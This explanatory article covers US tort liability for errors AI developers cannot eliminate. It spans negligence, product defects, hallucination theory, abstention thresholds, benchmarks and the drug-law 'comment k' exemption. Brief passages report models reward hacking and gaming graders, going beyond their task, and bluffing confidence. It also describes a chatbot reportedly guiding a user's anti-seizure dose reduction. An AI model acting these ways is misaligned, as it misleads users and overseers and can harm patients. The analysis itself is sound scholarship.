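# Liability for AI errors that developers cannot eliminate

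## Negligence, strict liability and product defects

Liability law for artificial intelligence (AI) determines who pays when an AI system hurts someone. In the United States it consists mostly of tort law, the largely judge-made rules that let an injured person sue for money without having had a contract with the defendant. Those rules are hard to apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people can use for many tasks the developer did not individually choose. Such models still make some mistakes, called residual errors, after the developer has taken every reasonable precaution known at the time. Drugs, vaccines and donated blood raised a similar problem long before AI, because each could injure people however carefully its makers worked. Courts and legislatures responded with warnings, exemptions, strict liability and compensation funds.

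A wrong medicine dose is a simple example. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested the mid-2025 versions of six freely available chatbots on three invented cases of patients with failing kidneys who were taking antibiotics. One patient was a two-year-old weighing 10 kilograms. In one run, Claude correctly calculated how fast the child's dialysis would clear the drug, but recommended 320 to 400 milligrams a day when the medical literature supports 800 to 1,200. On average, the six chatbots' doses agreed with the literature 63% of the time. Asking the same chatbot the same question again could produce a daily dose up to eleven times as high. Newer models have since replaced those versions, but an error rate can fall substantially without reaching zero.

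Suppose a developer has done everything a sensible firm would do about dosing errors. A hospital builds the model into a tool for its nurses. A nurse asks for a dose to treat a child's infection, the answer is far too low, and the infection leaves the child with lasting injuries. The child and the family bear the loss unless the law shifts it to the nurse, the hospital or the developer, and the developer will argue that it was careful.

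Courts already have medication cases before them, though in real suits the parties usually dispute whether the developer took reasonable care. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), the chatbot helped her cut her daily dose of an anti-seizure drug from 400 milligrams towards zero, and she died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her parents allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

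Bowen Wan was a user of the model. The child in the hospital is a third party, someone who may get hurt without ever having touched the software. The hospital stands between the child and the developer as the deployer, the firm that builds the model into a service. Whether the victim is a user or a third party matters a good deal, because users, unlike the child, have to some extent chosen the risk. They can read a warning, they accept terms of service, and they get the benefit of the product. American courts once let only the buyer sue the maker of a faulty product, but they dropped that rule in the early twentieth century, when the car arrived, and since then a pedestrian has been able to sue the manufacturer as well as the driver. According to an article on the legal site Lawfare, a firm now owes care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, and a contract can sometimes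 limit that duty but does not create it.

### What the injured person has to prove

The ordinary tort claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Super Lawyers' *Liability and Risk Management* sets out its four elements for AI cases: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty, the breach caused the harm both in fact and in a reasonably foreseeable way, and there was an injury.

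In the hospital case, duty is easy to establish because a developer can foresee that people will ask about doses, but causation is harder. The hospital may argue that the child would have fared no better on the right dose, and the developer may argue that any competent nurse would have caught the mistake. The child's bodily injury clearly counts as damage, but other losses often do not. Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. Under existing doctrine, the customer may have no claim against anyone, because negligence law covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances.

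A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which cover harms such as lost wages, medical bills and pain. A court may also award punitive damages to punish conduct much worse than carelessness, so a developer that took reasonable care is unlikely to owe them.

A negligence claim over a residual error fails if the developer took every reasonable precaution, because there was no breach of duty, however badly the victim was hurt. A careless developer may also escape liability, since it holds the evidence about how it trained and tested the model. Ramakrishnan points out that the cost of obtaining that evidence lowers the settlements victims can get and may keep some of them from suing.

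### The Hand formula

What counts as reasonable care? The best-known answer comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier after a tug's crew had adjusted its mooring lines. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller holed it, and sank with its cargo of flour. Tugs close by had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak, because the barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, reasoned that the owner's duty to keep someone aboard depended on three things: the probability P that the barge would break away, the size L of the resulting loss, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who leaves out a precaution is at fault if

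B < P × L.

The court found that the owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours, and made it bear a third of the loss from the sinking. The formula therefore began as a test of a victim's own carelessness, though lawyers now apply it mainly to defendants. Courts can use the same reasoning to reduce what a careless chatbot user recovers.

Some invented figures show how it works for a model. A developer's model answers a million dosing questions a year. Without safeguards, ten of the answers lead to a serious injury, and each injury costs the patient $500,000. Software that checks every dose against a standard drug reference would cost $1 million a year, or $1 an answer, and prevent eight of the ten injuries. It would lower the probability of injury by eight in a million per answer, which is worth $4 at $500,000 an injury. This is more than the $1 the check costs, so a developer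 that leaves it out is negligent.

The developer could also pay pharmacists to read every answer before it reaches the nurse. This would cost another $6 million a year and prevent one of the two remaining injuries. That is $6 per answer for a benefit of 50 cents, so a careful developer may leave the review out. Nobody knows how to prevent the other injury.

| Precautions taken | Yearly cost of precautions | Loss from injuries | Developer's total cost under negligence | Developer's total cost under strict liability |
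|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $5 million | $4 million | $5 million |
| Dose check | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Dose check and pharmacists | $7 million | $0.5 million | $7 million | $7.5 million |

The last column applies strict liability, which is liability for harm without proof of a failure to take care. The $4 million in the first row assumes that a court would charge a negligent developer only for the eight injuries that the dose check would have prevented. Under either rule, the developer's cheapest course is to install the check and do without the pharmacists. Two injuries would remain, and the argument over residual error is about who should bear the $1 million a year that they cost. The patients bear it under negligence and the developer under strict liability.

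The choice of rule has some effect on conduct. A strictly liable developer would have reason to spend up to $1 million a year on a new method that prevented the last two injuries, while a developer under negligence has no such reason to look for one. In real cases, judges and juries estimate all three quantities after the event, often roughly, and P may be little more than a guess for a model with countless uses. Scholars disagree about which rule suits AI better, but Ramakrishnan is definite that, under current law, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

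### Restatements and the three kinds of defect

American law has a form of strict liability for makers of goods, and much of its wording comes from Restatements, which are written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars founded in 1923. The Institute writes them to turn the scattered decisions of many courts into clear rules, and says they cover both the law as it stands and the law as a court might properly state it (American Law Institute, 2025). A Restatement is not itself law, but judges find it persuasive and sometimes adopt its rules into their state's law, as the teaching site Open Casebook explains. Courts had cited Restatements more than 210,000 times by July 2019, by the Institute's own count. The law review article *Relying on Restatements* attributes their appeal to the combination of legal substance and statute-like wording, and warns that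 courts that rely on this wording can unknowingly limit their own power to make law.

Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from 1965, makes a commercial seller liable for physical harm from a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer", even if the seller "has exercised all possible care". The vast majority of states adopted it, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open torts casebook. According to Catherine Sharkey's *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), judges at the time were persuaded because manufacturers were in the best position to prevent accidents and could spread the losses through insurance or prices, while victims could hardly prove what had gone wrong on an assembly line.

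Strict product liability still requires a defect, and a product can injure people while working exactly as it should. The Restatement (Third), published in 1998, sorts defects into three kinds:

- A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes one unit depart from its intended design. Sharkey's example is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack in the glass. The maker is liable however careful it was.
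- A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, and every unit has it. Under the Restatement (Third) the plaintiff must point to a reasonable alternative design that would have been safer, although many courts use other tests.
- A warning defect is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

How a defect is classified can affect what a plaintiff must prove. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), the rear axle assembly of a nearly new pickup truck came apart. The owner said this caused his crash, but Ford argued that it resulted from the crash. A jury awarded the owner $215,380 for a manufacturing defect. The Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the trial court had not asked the jury whether the truck departed from Ford's specifications. In Texas, a product's failure alone is not generally enough to prove that it was defective.

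The wrong dose does not fit comfortably into any of the three categories of defect: manufacturing, design or warning. It is hard to call it a manufacturing defect because every copy of the model is the same, so there is no faulty copy to compare with sound ones, even though the developer certainly never meant the model to give that answer. It is hard to call it a design defect because, by definition, no reasonable alternative design would have prevented a residual error. And the developer can answer a warning claim by saying that it told users to check every dose. Only the rule for manufacturing defects is fully strict. Sharkey describes the test that most courts apply to designs as "negligence-inflected", and they judge warnings by reasonableness too. A patient who sues under product liability may therefore bear the loss herself, as she would have under negligence.

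All this assumes that a model is a product. Ramakrishnan finds that no state's courts have clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. If it is a service, negligence law applies. Sharkey would treat AI as a product because of the scale of harm it can do. She adds that the developer of an underlying model could then be liable as the supplier of a defective component, even if another firm built the finished service.

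No Restatement deals with AI liability. In 2024 the American Law Institute began a project on it, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, limited to bodily injury and property damage. The Institute chose the form of Principles, which mainly address legislatures, agencies and private bodies. Mark Geistfeld, who leads the project with Ramakrishnan, explained in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that there were not yet enough decided cases to restate. The project's advisers were still meeting to discuss a draft in June 2026.

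### What liability is for

Whether the two patients or the developer should bear the $1 million depends on what liability is meant to achieve. Economists put deterrence first. The threat of damages should lead firms to take precautions that cost less than the harm they avert. This is the Hand formula again, applied by the firm. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, connects deterrence with the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That party may not be the developer, since a hospital that already employs pharmacists may catch a bad dose for much less than $6 an answer.

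Strict liability serves the goal of compensation better than negligence does, provided that the developer can pay and the family can prove causation. A child with lasting injuries needs the same care whether or not anyone was at fault, but negligence provides no compensation when no one was.

Spreading losses is a related but separate aim. Losing $500,000 each may ruin two families, but the same $1 million spread over the price of a million answers adds a dollar to each. The objection is that liability is an expensive way to buy insurance. Geistfeld argues that expanding liability would substantially raise the cost of compensating injuries through insurance, and that the usual case for strict liability leaves this out.

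Another consideration is fairness between the firm and the victim. It can seem unfair to make a firm pay when it did nothing wrong, but equally unfair that it profits from an activity it knows will injure a few people each year and leaves them to bear the costs. Ramakrishnan thinks that both legal doctrine and ordinary moral thought are deeply divided on this point. A user who knew that the model made mistakes and relied on it anyway has a weaker complaint than the child in the hospital, who took no part in the decision and gained nothing from the time the nurse saved.

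The last aim is to keep useful products available. Much of the good a model does goes to patients and the public rather than to its developer, but a strictly liable developer pays for all the harm. Ramakrishnan's main worry about stricter rules is that developers would therefore hold back valuable functions. In the invented example, the developer could avoid the $1 million by having the model refuse every question about doses. If nurses then made more mistakes on their own than the model had made, more patients would be hurt, and none of them would have a claim against the developer. Similar worries led American courts to treat prescription drugs differently from other products.

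## Which AI errors cannot be eliminated

A developer that says it could not have eliminated the last few dosing errors may mean any of four things:

- The error is impossible to remove in principle. No method could ever produce a model without it.
- The error is impossible to remove with present knowledge, though somebody may find a way next year.
- The developer could remove the error, but only by making the model less useful, for instance by having it refuse every question about doses.
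- The error is predictable as a rate but not in the single case. The developer knows that about two answers in a million will injure someone and has no idea which two.

The term "residual error" depends on the claim about present knowledge, because it refers to precautions known at the time. The other claims may or may not be true of the same error. They are easiest to test on hallucinations, false statements a model presents as fact, because mathematicians and computer scientists have studied those most closely. The results differ for safeguards that people deliberately try to defeat and for harmful behaviour that nobody foresaw.

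### Facts that appear only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. A birthday is an arbitrary fact that cannot be worked out from a rule, so a model that did not learn it in training can only guess.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), two of the same researchers, Kalai and Vempala, had already worked out how often a model should be expected to invent such facts. They first estimate how much the training data leave out, using a method devised by Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list. If she crossed out one sighting at random, there would be a 20% chance that its species appeared nowhere else on the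 list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is therefore also about 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the facts in a body of text occur exactly once, about 20% of the facts in further text of the same kind will be new.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance of rain. Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict a huge body of text, and good prediction requires calibration. A calibrated model must assign some probability to facts that were not in its training data. In the example, about 20% of the facts it produces will be of this kind.

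But the model has no means of telling which of the unseen statements are true. For every true sentence about what some stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday, and where, there are vastly more false ones that sound just as likely. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound, which holds for at least 99% of possible training sets, is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible false ones) − 7/√n,

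where n is the number of training documents. With a hundred million documents the last term is less than a thousandth. The bound holds even if the training data contain no mistakes at all. It does need an assumption about how evenly probability is spread over the unseen statements, and *Innovation* (2026) notes that without this assumption the bound becomes empty once the body of text is large enough.

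The 2025 paper extended the result to models that respond to questions, and its version also works for birthdays, which have only 364 wrong dates for each right one. It also gives a more general argument, covering errors of any kind, that writing valid text is in one sense harder than recognising it. A language model can be used to classify statements by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the model misclassifies 10% of an even mixture of valid statements and errors in this way, it will produce errors at least 20% of the time, apart from some small corrections.

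The bound applies to a base model, which has only been through pretraining. Post-training can then lower the hallucination rate by making the model less well calibrated. The results therefore do not support the claim that hallucination cannot be removed in principle, and Kalai and Vempala themselves reject that reading.

The bound is also of little help to a developer in some of the best-known cases. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief that cited six court opinions invented by ChatGPT. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references to books and articles, because a real publication usually appears many times in the training data. The same seems true of reported court decisions. The bound also does not explain errors in the standard dose of a common drug, which many reference works list, or in adjusting that dose for weight, which is rule-based arithmetic.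 It is more relevant to rare combinations that few sources may discuss, such as an antibiotic for a toddler on dialysis.

### The computability argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that hallucination is impossible in principle to eliminate. They imagine a function that gives the one correct answer to every possible question, and say that a model hallucinates whenever its answer differs from the function's. Their proof uses the diagonal argument, which the mathematician Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

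If every possible model and every question is numbered, the correct answers can be chosen so that each model is wrong infinitely often. The correct answer to question 1 must differ from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 must differ from the answers of models 1 and 2, and the correct answer to question 100 must differ from the answers of the first 100 models. Model 7 is then wrong on question 7 and on every question after it. More data or a better design does not help, because the improved model is already on the list.

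The proof is sound, but it defines its "correct answers" solely to make the models wrong, and there is no reason to think that the truth about drug doses has this form. Xu and colleagues also concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem does not cover models that use outside knowledge, such as a database. Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample to inevitability: a program that uses a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program makes no errors, but few people would find it useful enough to buy.

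A model could make infinitely many errors without users noticing, for example if it were wrong only about questions longer than a billion words. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that a suitable training method with enough good data can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small, even where Xu and colleagues' theorem holds. They conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the fault lies in the data or the algorithm.

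The question is then whether anyone currently knows how to remove an error, rather than whether it can be removed in principle. Enough good data may not exist, particularly for facts that someone wrote down only once, and Suzuki and colleagues exclude cases in which the training data differ from the real world. But algorithms improve. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The same company's R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and found the one D. Kalai and colleagues take this as a sign that V3 was a poor model for the task. A claim that nobody knows how to remove an error can therefore go out of date quickly, so it should include a date.

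### When a model should decline to answer

A model can avoid errors by declining to answer, but testing and training can reward it for guessing. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students taking an exam that awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who doesn't know the answer should still guess, because a guess may earn a point and a wrong answer loses none. Nine of the ten popular AI benchmarks they examined were graded this way, so a developer that tunes its model to do well on them rewards guessing. The people who rate a model's answers during training can make this worse. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so the model learns to sound sure.

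Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering is better than abstaining when the expected score, p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), is more than zero, where p is the model's confidence and t is the threshold. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > t(1 − p), which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

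With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which does not match its formula.) At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should decline. Ordinary grading corresponds to t = 0, where any guess is worth making, while at t = 0.9 a wrong answer loses 9 points.

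Some invented figures show what a developer gains and loses by raising the threshold. Suppose nurses ask a model 1,000 questions about doses, and the model's confidence matches how often it is right. Its confidence is 95% for 600 answers, 80% for 200 and 40% for the other 200.

| Threshold | Right answers | Wrong answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 810 | 190 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 730 | 70 | 200 |
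| 0.9 | 570 | 30 | 400 |

The first increase in the threshold prevents 120 wrong answers but loses 80 right ones. The second prevents only 40 wrong answers and loses 160 right ones. To eliminate the last 30 errors, the developer would have to raise the threshold above 0.95, and the model would then answer nothing. The usefulness lost by preventing hallucinations therefore varies, and this loss is a stronger excuse for the last 30 errors than for the first 120.

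Real models do not judge their certainty this well. Larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, according to research reviewed in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), but post-training made the calibration of OpenAI's GPT-4 noticeably worse. Letting a model search the web or a database reduces hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

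Someone also has to choose the threshold. Ideally the penalty for a wrong answer would match the harm it does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the application and the user. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot easily tell whether a question comes from a nurse about to give an injection or a student revising for an exam. A hospital that builds the model into its own tool knows much more about who will use it and for what.

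### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has built a benchmark that penalises guessing. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics in fields such as health, law and software. The models had no search tools and were told to answer only if they were confident. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore loses one point, which corresponds to a threshold of t = 0.5. In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

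The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. The other questions in that group are those on which the model gave a partial answer or admitted that it did not know. A model with a rate of 50% therefore gave wrong answers to half of that group, not half of all questions. The table gives autumn 2026 results on the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which has 3,000 questions.

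| Model | Right answers, share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | about 68% or more | 59% | up to about 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | about 59% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | below 49% | 4% | about 2% to 4% |

The hallucination rates were measured, and most of the other columns were calculated from those rates and the published scores. The calculation for Astra relies on its accuracy rank. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Astra second, behind Claude Fable 5.2. The earlier Claude Fable 5.1 had led with 68% at the start of November.

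Out of every hundred questions, Opus 5.5 gets about six more right than Carbon, and about twelve more wrong. Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Opus scores 65 and Carbon scores 59. With the benchmark's own penalty of one point, Carbon scores 54 and Opus scores 48. With a penalty of three points, which corresponds to t = 0.75, Carbon scores about 45 and Opus scores about 13.

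All four models still give some wrong answers, which is consistent with the view that some error is inevitable. But the rates differ by a factor of almost fifteen, and mathematics alone can hardly account for that, so part of the error rate depends on developers' choices. Because models from different companies also differ in knowledge, it is cleaner to compare one company's models over time. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on the older version of the test, the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the same version, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

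Results from 2025 make it hard for a developer to argue that it did not know how to do better at the time. When OpenAI's GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku was already at 26%, although Haiku answered far fewer questions correctly, only 16%. OpenAI researchers had also published their explanation of why models guess two months before the benchmark appeared. The incentives have since shifted a little. Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives accuracy a weight of 10% in the overall ranking of models and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%, so a model gets some credit for declining to answer.

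Hallucination best fits the claim about rates. When Jackson and colleagues ran the test ten times on a sample of models, the scores barely changed. A developer can measure in advance how often its model will be wrong on a given kind of question, but may still be unable to tell which answers are wrong until someone checks them. The questions in this benchmark are deliberately hard, so a hospital would have to measure the rate on its own questions.

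*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) argues that single cases are predictable too. It uses a model from physics to calculate the step at which a legal brief tips from sound analysis into invented precedents. In its simulation of the *Mata* brief, six correct passages come before the first fabrication, so a lawyer who checks only the opening would be falsely reassured. The warning about spot checks is sensible, but the calculation is weak evidence about real systems because it reduces a network with billions of parameters to a single component and represents "correct law" and "harmful falsehood" by a few numbers that the researchers assigned. The measured rates already establish the paper's broader conclusion that fabrication is a foreseeable risk.

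### Safeguards that people try to defeat

Developers train their models to refuse requests that would help someone do serious harm, and they may add filters that check the models' inputs and outputs. Some users try to get around these safeguards by disguising their requests.

Misuse is also avoidable in principle, because a model that refuses everything cannot be misused. But a useful model will make some errors that better engineering cannot remove. A nurse and a poisoner can type the same question about how much of a drug is fatal. A filter that sees only the text must treat them alike, so it will either help the poisoner or fail the nurse. Kalai and colleagues leave such cases out of their theory because the right response depends on context outside the conversation. A hospital login would supply some of that context, but without it a developer can reduce one kind of mistake only by making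 more of the other.

In most cases the text does contain clues, and a better filter would catch more of them. Xu and colleagues think explicitly programmed guardrails are more powerful than training examples, but they call it an open problem whether such guardrails can work at real-world scale. This supports only a claim about present knowledge, and because it is a brief remark in a 2024 paper about hallucination, it is weak evidence about the safeguards of late 2026.

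The more important difference from hallucination is that people deliberately look for these errors. Suzuki and colleagues can call rare failures negligible because they assume that each question has a fixed probability of being asked. But someone trying to defeat a safeguard seeks out the rare cases. Suppose a filter misses one in 100,000 harmful requests as people normally word them. Once someone finds a wording that gets through, they can reuse and share it, and the filter's failure rate on requests that copy it may be close to 100%.

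A developer therefore cannot forecast failures under manipulation the way it can forecast hallucinations. The rate depends on how hard people try and what they have learned from each other, so last month's rate may not predict next month's well. The developer can still block a wording once it becomes known. The standard of ordinary care applies to how quickly it does so, even if that standard did not apply to the first failure.

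### Behaviour nobody foresaw

Whether anyone foresaw a behaviour depends on how narrowly one describes it. In reward hacking, for example, a model learns to get high marks from whatever grades it in training without doing what its developer wanted. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complained of this in GPT-6.2 Astra shortly after the model's release. He found the model very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user meant, and prone to going beyond its task. This is one observer's judgement, and he gives no rate. But the pattern is not new, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* uses the same term for models that learn to bluff because raters like confidence. A developer can foresee that its next model will find some unwanted way to get high marks without foreseeing that it will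 delete a particular customer's files.

Developers cannot take precautions aimed at a specific behaviour that nobody has imagined, so in that limited sense they cannot eliminate it with present knowledge. Once someone notices the behaviour, developers no longer have that excuse. Some habits are then easy to correct. Kalai and colleagues mention models that began too many replies with "Certainly", which a developer can fix with a single test because the fix does not affect anything else. Bluffing has lasted longer because it raises scores on so many tests.

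Developers can take general precautions, such as trying a model out on a small scale and watching what it does, without having to guess its behaviour. They can also use the incidents they observe to estimate roughly how likely a new kind of incident is, because Turing's method works for incidents as well as for birds. Suppose a developer has recorded 200 harmful incidents, and 30 of them are the only one of their kind. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is then about 30 in 200, or 15%. This estimate assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones, which may stop being true when the developer releases a new model or customers find new uses for the old one. It also doesn't measure how harmful a new kind of incident would be. The developer could lower the risk by confining the model to a short list of tasks, but it would then no longer be selling a general-purpose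 model.

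## The exception for unavoidably unsafe drugs

A properly tested drug can still injure a few patients in every million, and its maker often cannot tell in advance which ones. When the American Law Institute was drafting section 402A, its rule of strict liability for defective products, some members feared that drug companies would have to pay for all such injuries. At the Institute's 1961 meeting, their motion to exempt prescription drugs failed, as did a second motion to state the exemption in an official comment accompanying the rule. William Prosser, the law professor in charge of the draft, then wrote a comment that treated drugs more leniently but did not plainly exempt them. *Drug Design Liability* (Henderson and Twerski, 2015) recounts this history and concludes that courts should stop trying to make sense of the resulting comment.

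### What comment k covers

Prosser's passage is known as comment k, and The Climate Change and Public Health Law Site's *Comment k* (2002) reproduces it in full. The passage concerns products that, given what anyone knows at the time, are "quite incapable of being made safe for their intended and ordinary use". His main example is Pasteur's rabies vaccine. The injections quite often did serious damage, but rabies always killed. Doctors were right to give the vaccine and companies to sell it, so Prosser did not want the law to treat it as defective.

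The protection applies only if the maker prepares the product properly and supplies proper directions and warnings, and if the benefits justify the risk. Even then, comment k removes only strict liability for the design. A patient can still sue over a manufacturing defect, such as a contaminated batch, or over a missing warning. She can also sue for negligence if the maker was careless in designing or testing the drug.

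Comment k does not cover manufacturing defects, so it would not protect an AI developer if a patient persuaded a court to classify a wrong dose as one.

Henderson and Twerski think that Prosser mixed up two ideas. His phrase about the state of human knowledge suggests a danger that science cannot yet detect or remove. His heading, "Unavoidably unsafe products", suggests a broader category of dangers that nobody can remove without also removing what makes the product useful. They give the example of a car, which would be very safe without an engine but useless for travel. Driving stays dangerous mainly because people choose to travel fast, however much engineers know.

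AI developers say that nobody knows how to prevent some errors, and that preventing others would make the model less useful. They must support the first claim by pointing to the state of research, and the second by measuring what users would lose. *Generic Product Risks* (Page, 1983) argues that strict liability should cover dangers that come from a product's design or nature, and finds comment k too ambiguous to settle the question.

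### Blanket exemption or case by case

The Supreme Court of California's *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988) is the leading decision for a blanket exemption. The plaintiffs said they had been injured in the womb by DES, a drug their mothers took to prevent miscarriage. They had brought at least 69 suits, and a typical one named 170 or more drug companies. The court held unanimously that a company is not strictly liable for a prescription drug if it prepared the drug properly and warned of the dangers that it knew of or could have discovered with the science of the time. The rule covers every prescription drug, regardless of how useful it is.

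The judges' main reason was that strict liability could reduce access to medicine, since companies might give up research or charge more than patients could afford. One of their examples was the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Lawsuits over it rose from one in 1978 to 219 in 1985, and the price of a dose went from 11 cents in 1982 to $11.40 in 1986, of which $8 was a reserve for insurance. The judges also noted that almost all states already followed comment k in those years, so while the figures are good evidence that litigation can make a useful product expensive, they are poor evidence that comment k prevents this.

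The judges conceded that it seemed unjust to protect the makers of thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, as fully as the makers of penicillin. A lower Californian court had tried to distinguish between such drugs in 1985, in *Kearl v. Lederle Laboratories*. Under its test, a trial judge would first hear evidence on whether the drug promised an exceptionally important benefit, whether its risk was substantial and unavoidable, and whether the public's interest in having it outweighed the interest in holding the maker accountable. The Supreme Court rejected this "mini-trial" because a company could not know beforehand how a judge would rule, two judges might disagree about the same drug, and the uncertainty would discourage research. Bexis (2011), a blogger on drug and device law, goes further, arguing that the idea of an unavoidably unsafe product is incompatible with any claim of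 defective design.

A year earlier, the Idaho Supreme Court had reached the opposite result in *Toner v. Lederle Laboratories* (1987). Kevin Toner was three months old when he received the same kind of combined vaccine and became paralysed from the waist down. Doctors expected one severe reaction per 100,000 to 310,000 doses. Toner's family argued that Lederle, the maker, should have developed a safer version. Another company had sold a vaccine that caused fewer mild reactions, but no study had shown that it caused fewer severe ones, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later refused to relicense it. The jury rejected the strict liability claim but found Lederle negligent and set damages at $1,131,200.

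On appeal, the Idaho judges pointed out that comment k does not cover every drug, since Prosser had written of "some" products and "many" drugs. A seller that wants the exemption must prove that no feasible alternative would have served the same purpose with less risk, taking cost into account, and that the benefits clearly outweighed the risks. The judges would assess both as of the time of distribution, using the best information then available to experts, not just what the seller knew. Comment k does not cover sales made after new information changes the balance of benefits and risks or after someone develops a safer design. It never blocks a negligence claim, because that would remove an incentive sellers need to design safely.

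Case-by-case rulings produce the disagreement that the Californian judges feared. In *White v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.*, the Ohio Supreme Court found Wyeth's whooping cough vaccine to be unavoidably unsafe. Like Lederle's vaccine, it contained whole killed bacteria. Justice Douglas (1988) agreed that courts should judge each product separately but thought that this vaccine did not qualify for the exception.

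In *Freeman v. Hoffman-La Roche, Inc.* (2000), the Nebraska Supreme Court dropped the state's blanket exemption for FDA-approved drugs and turned comment k into a defence that the company must prove. Aimee Freeman had taken Accutane, an acne drug, for about eight weeks in 1995 and said that it had given her ulcerative colitis and other illnesses. Under the new rule, she had only to plead that the drug was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The company could escape strict liability by showing that it had made the drug properly and warned adequately, that the benefits justified the risks, and that nobody could have made the drug safer at the time. The ruling allowed Freeman to sue, but she eventually lost on causation. In 2018 the same court upheld the exclusion of her expert witness, as Bloomberg Law's *Hoffmann-La Roche Fends Off Accutane Injury Appeal* (2018) reported.

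In 1988 the California court believed that almost every state that had adopted comment k applied it to all prescription drugs. Twelve years later the Nebraska court counted only a few states that did so, and a clear majority that decided case by case. Henderson and Twerski report that courts have used at least eight different standards.

### A drug that no doctor should prescribe

Henderson and Twerski, who led the work on the product liability part of the Restatement (Third), had by then drafted a replacement in section 6(c). Under that section, a drug's design is defective only if its risks are so great, compared with its benefits, that reasonable and fully informed health-care providers would not prescribe it for any class of patients. A drug that is wrong for 95% of patients passes this test if it is right for the other 5%.

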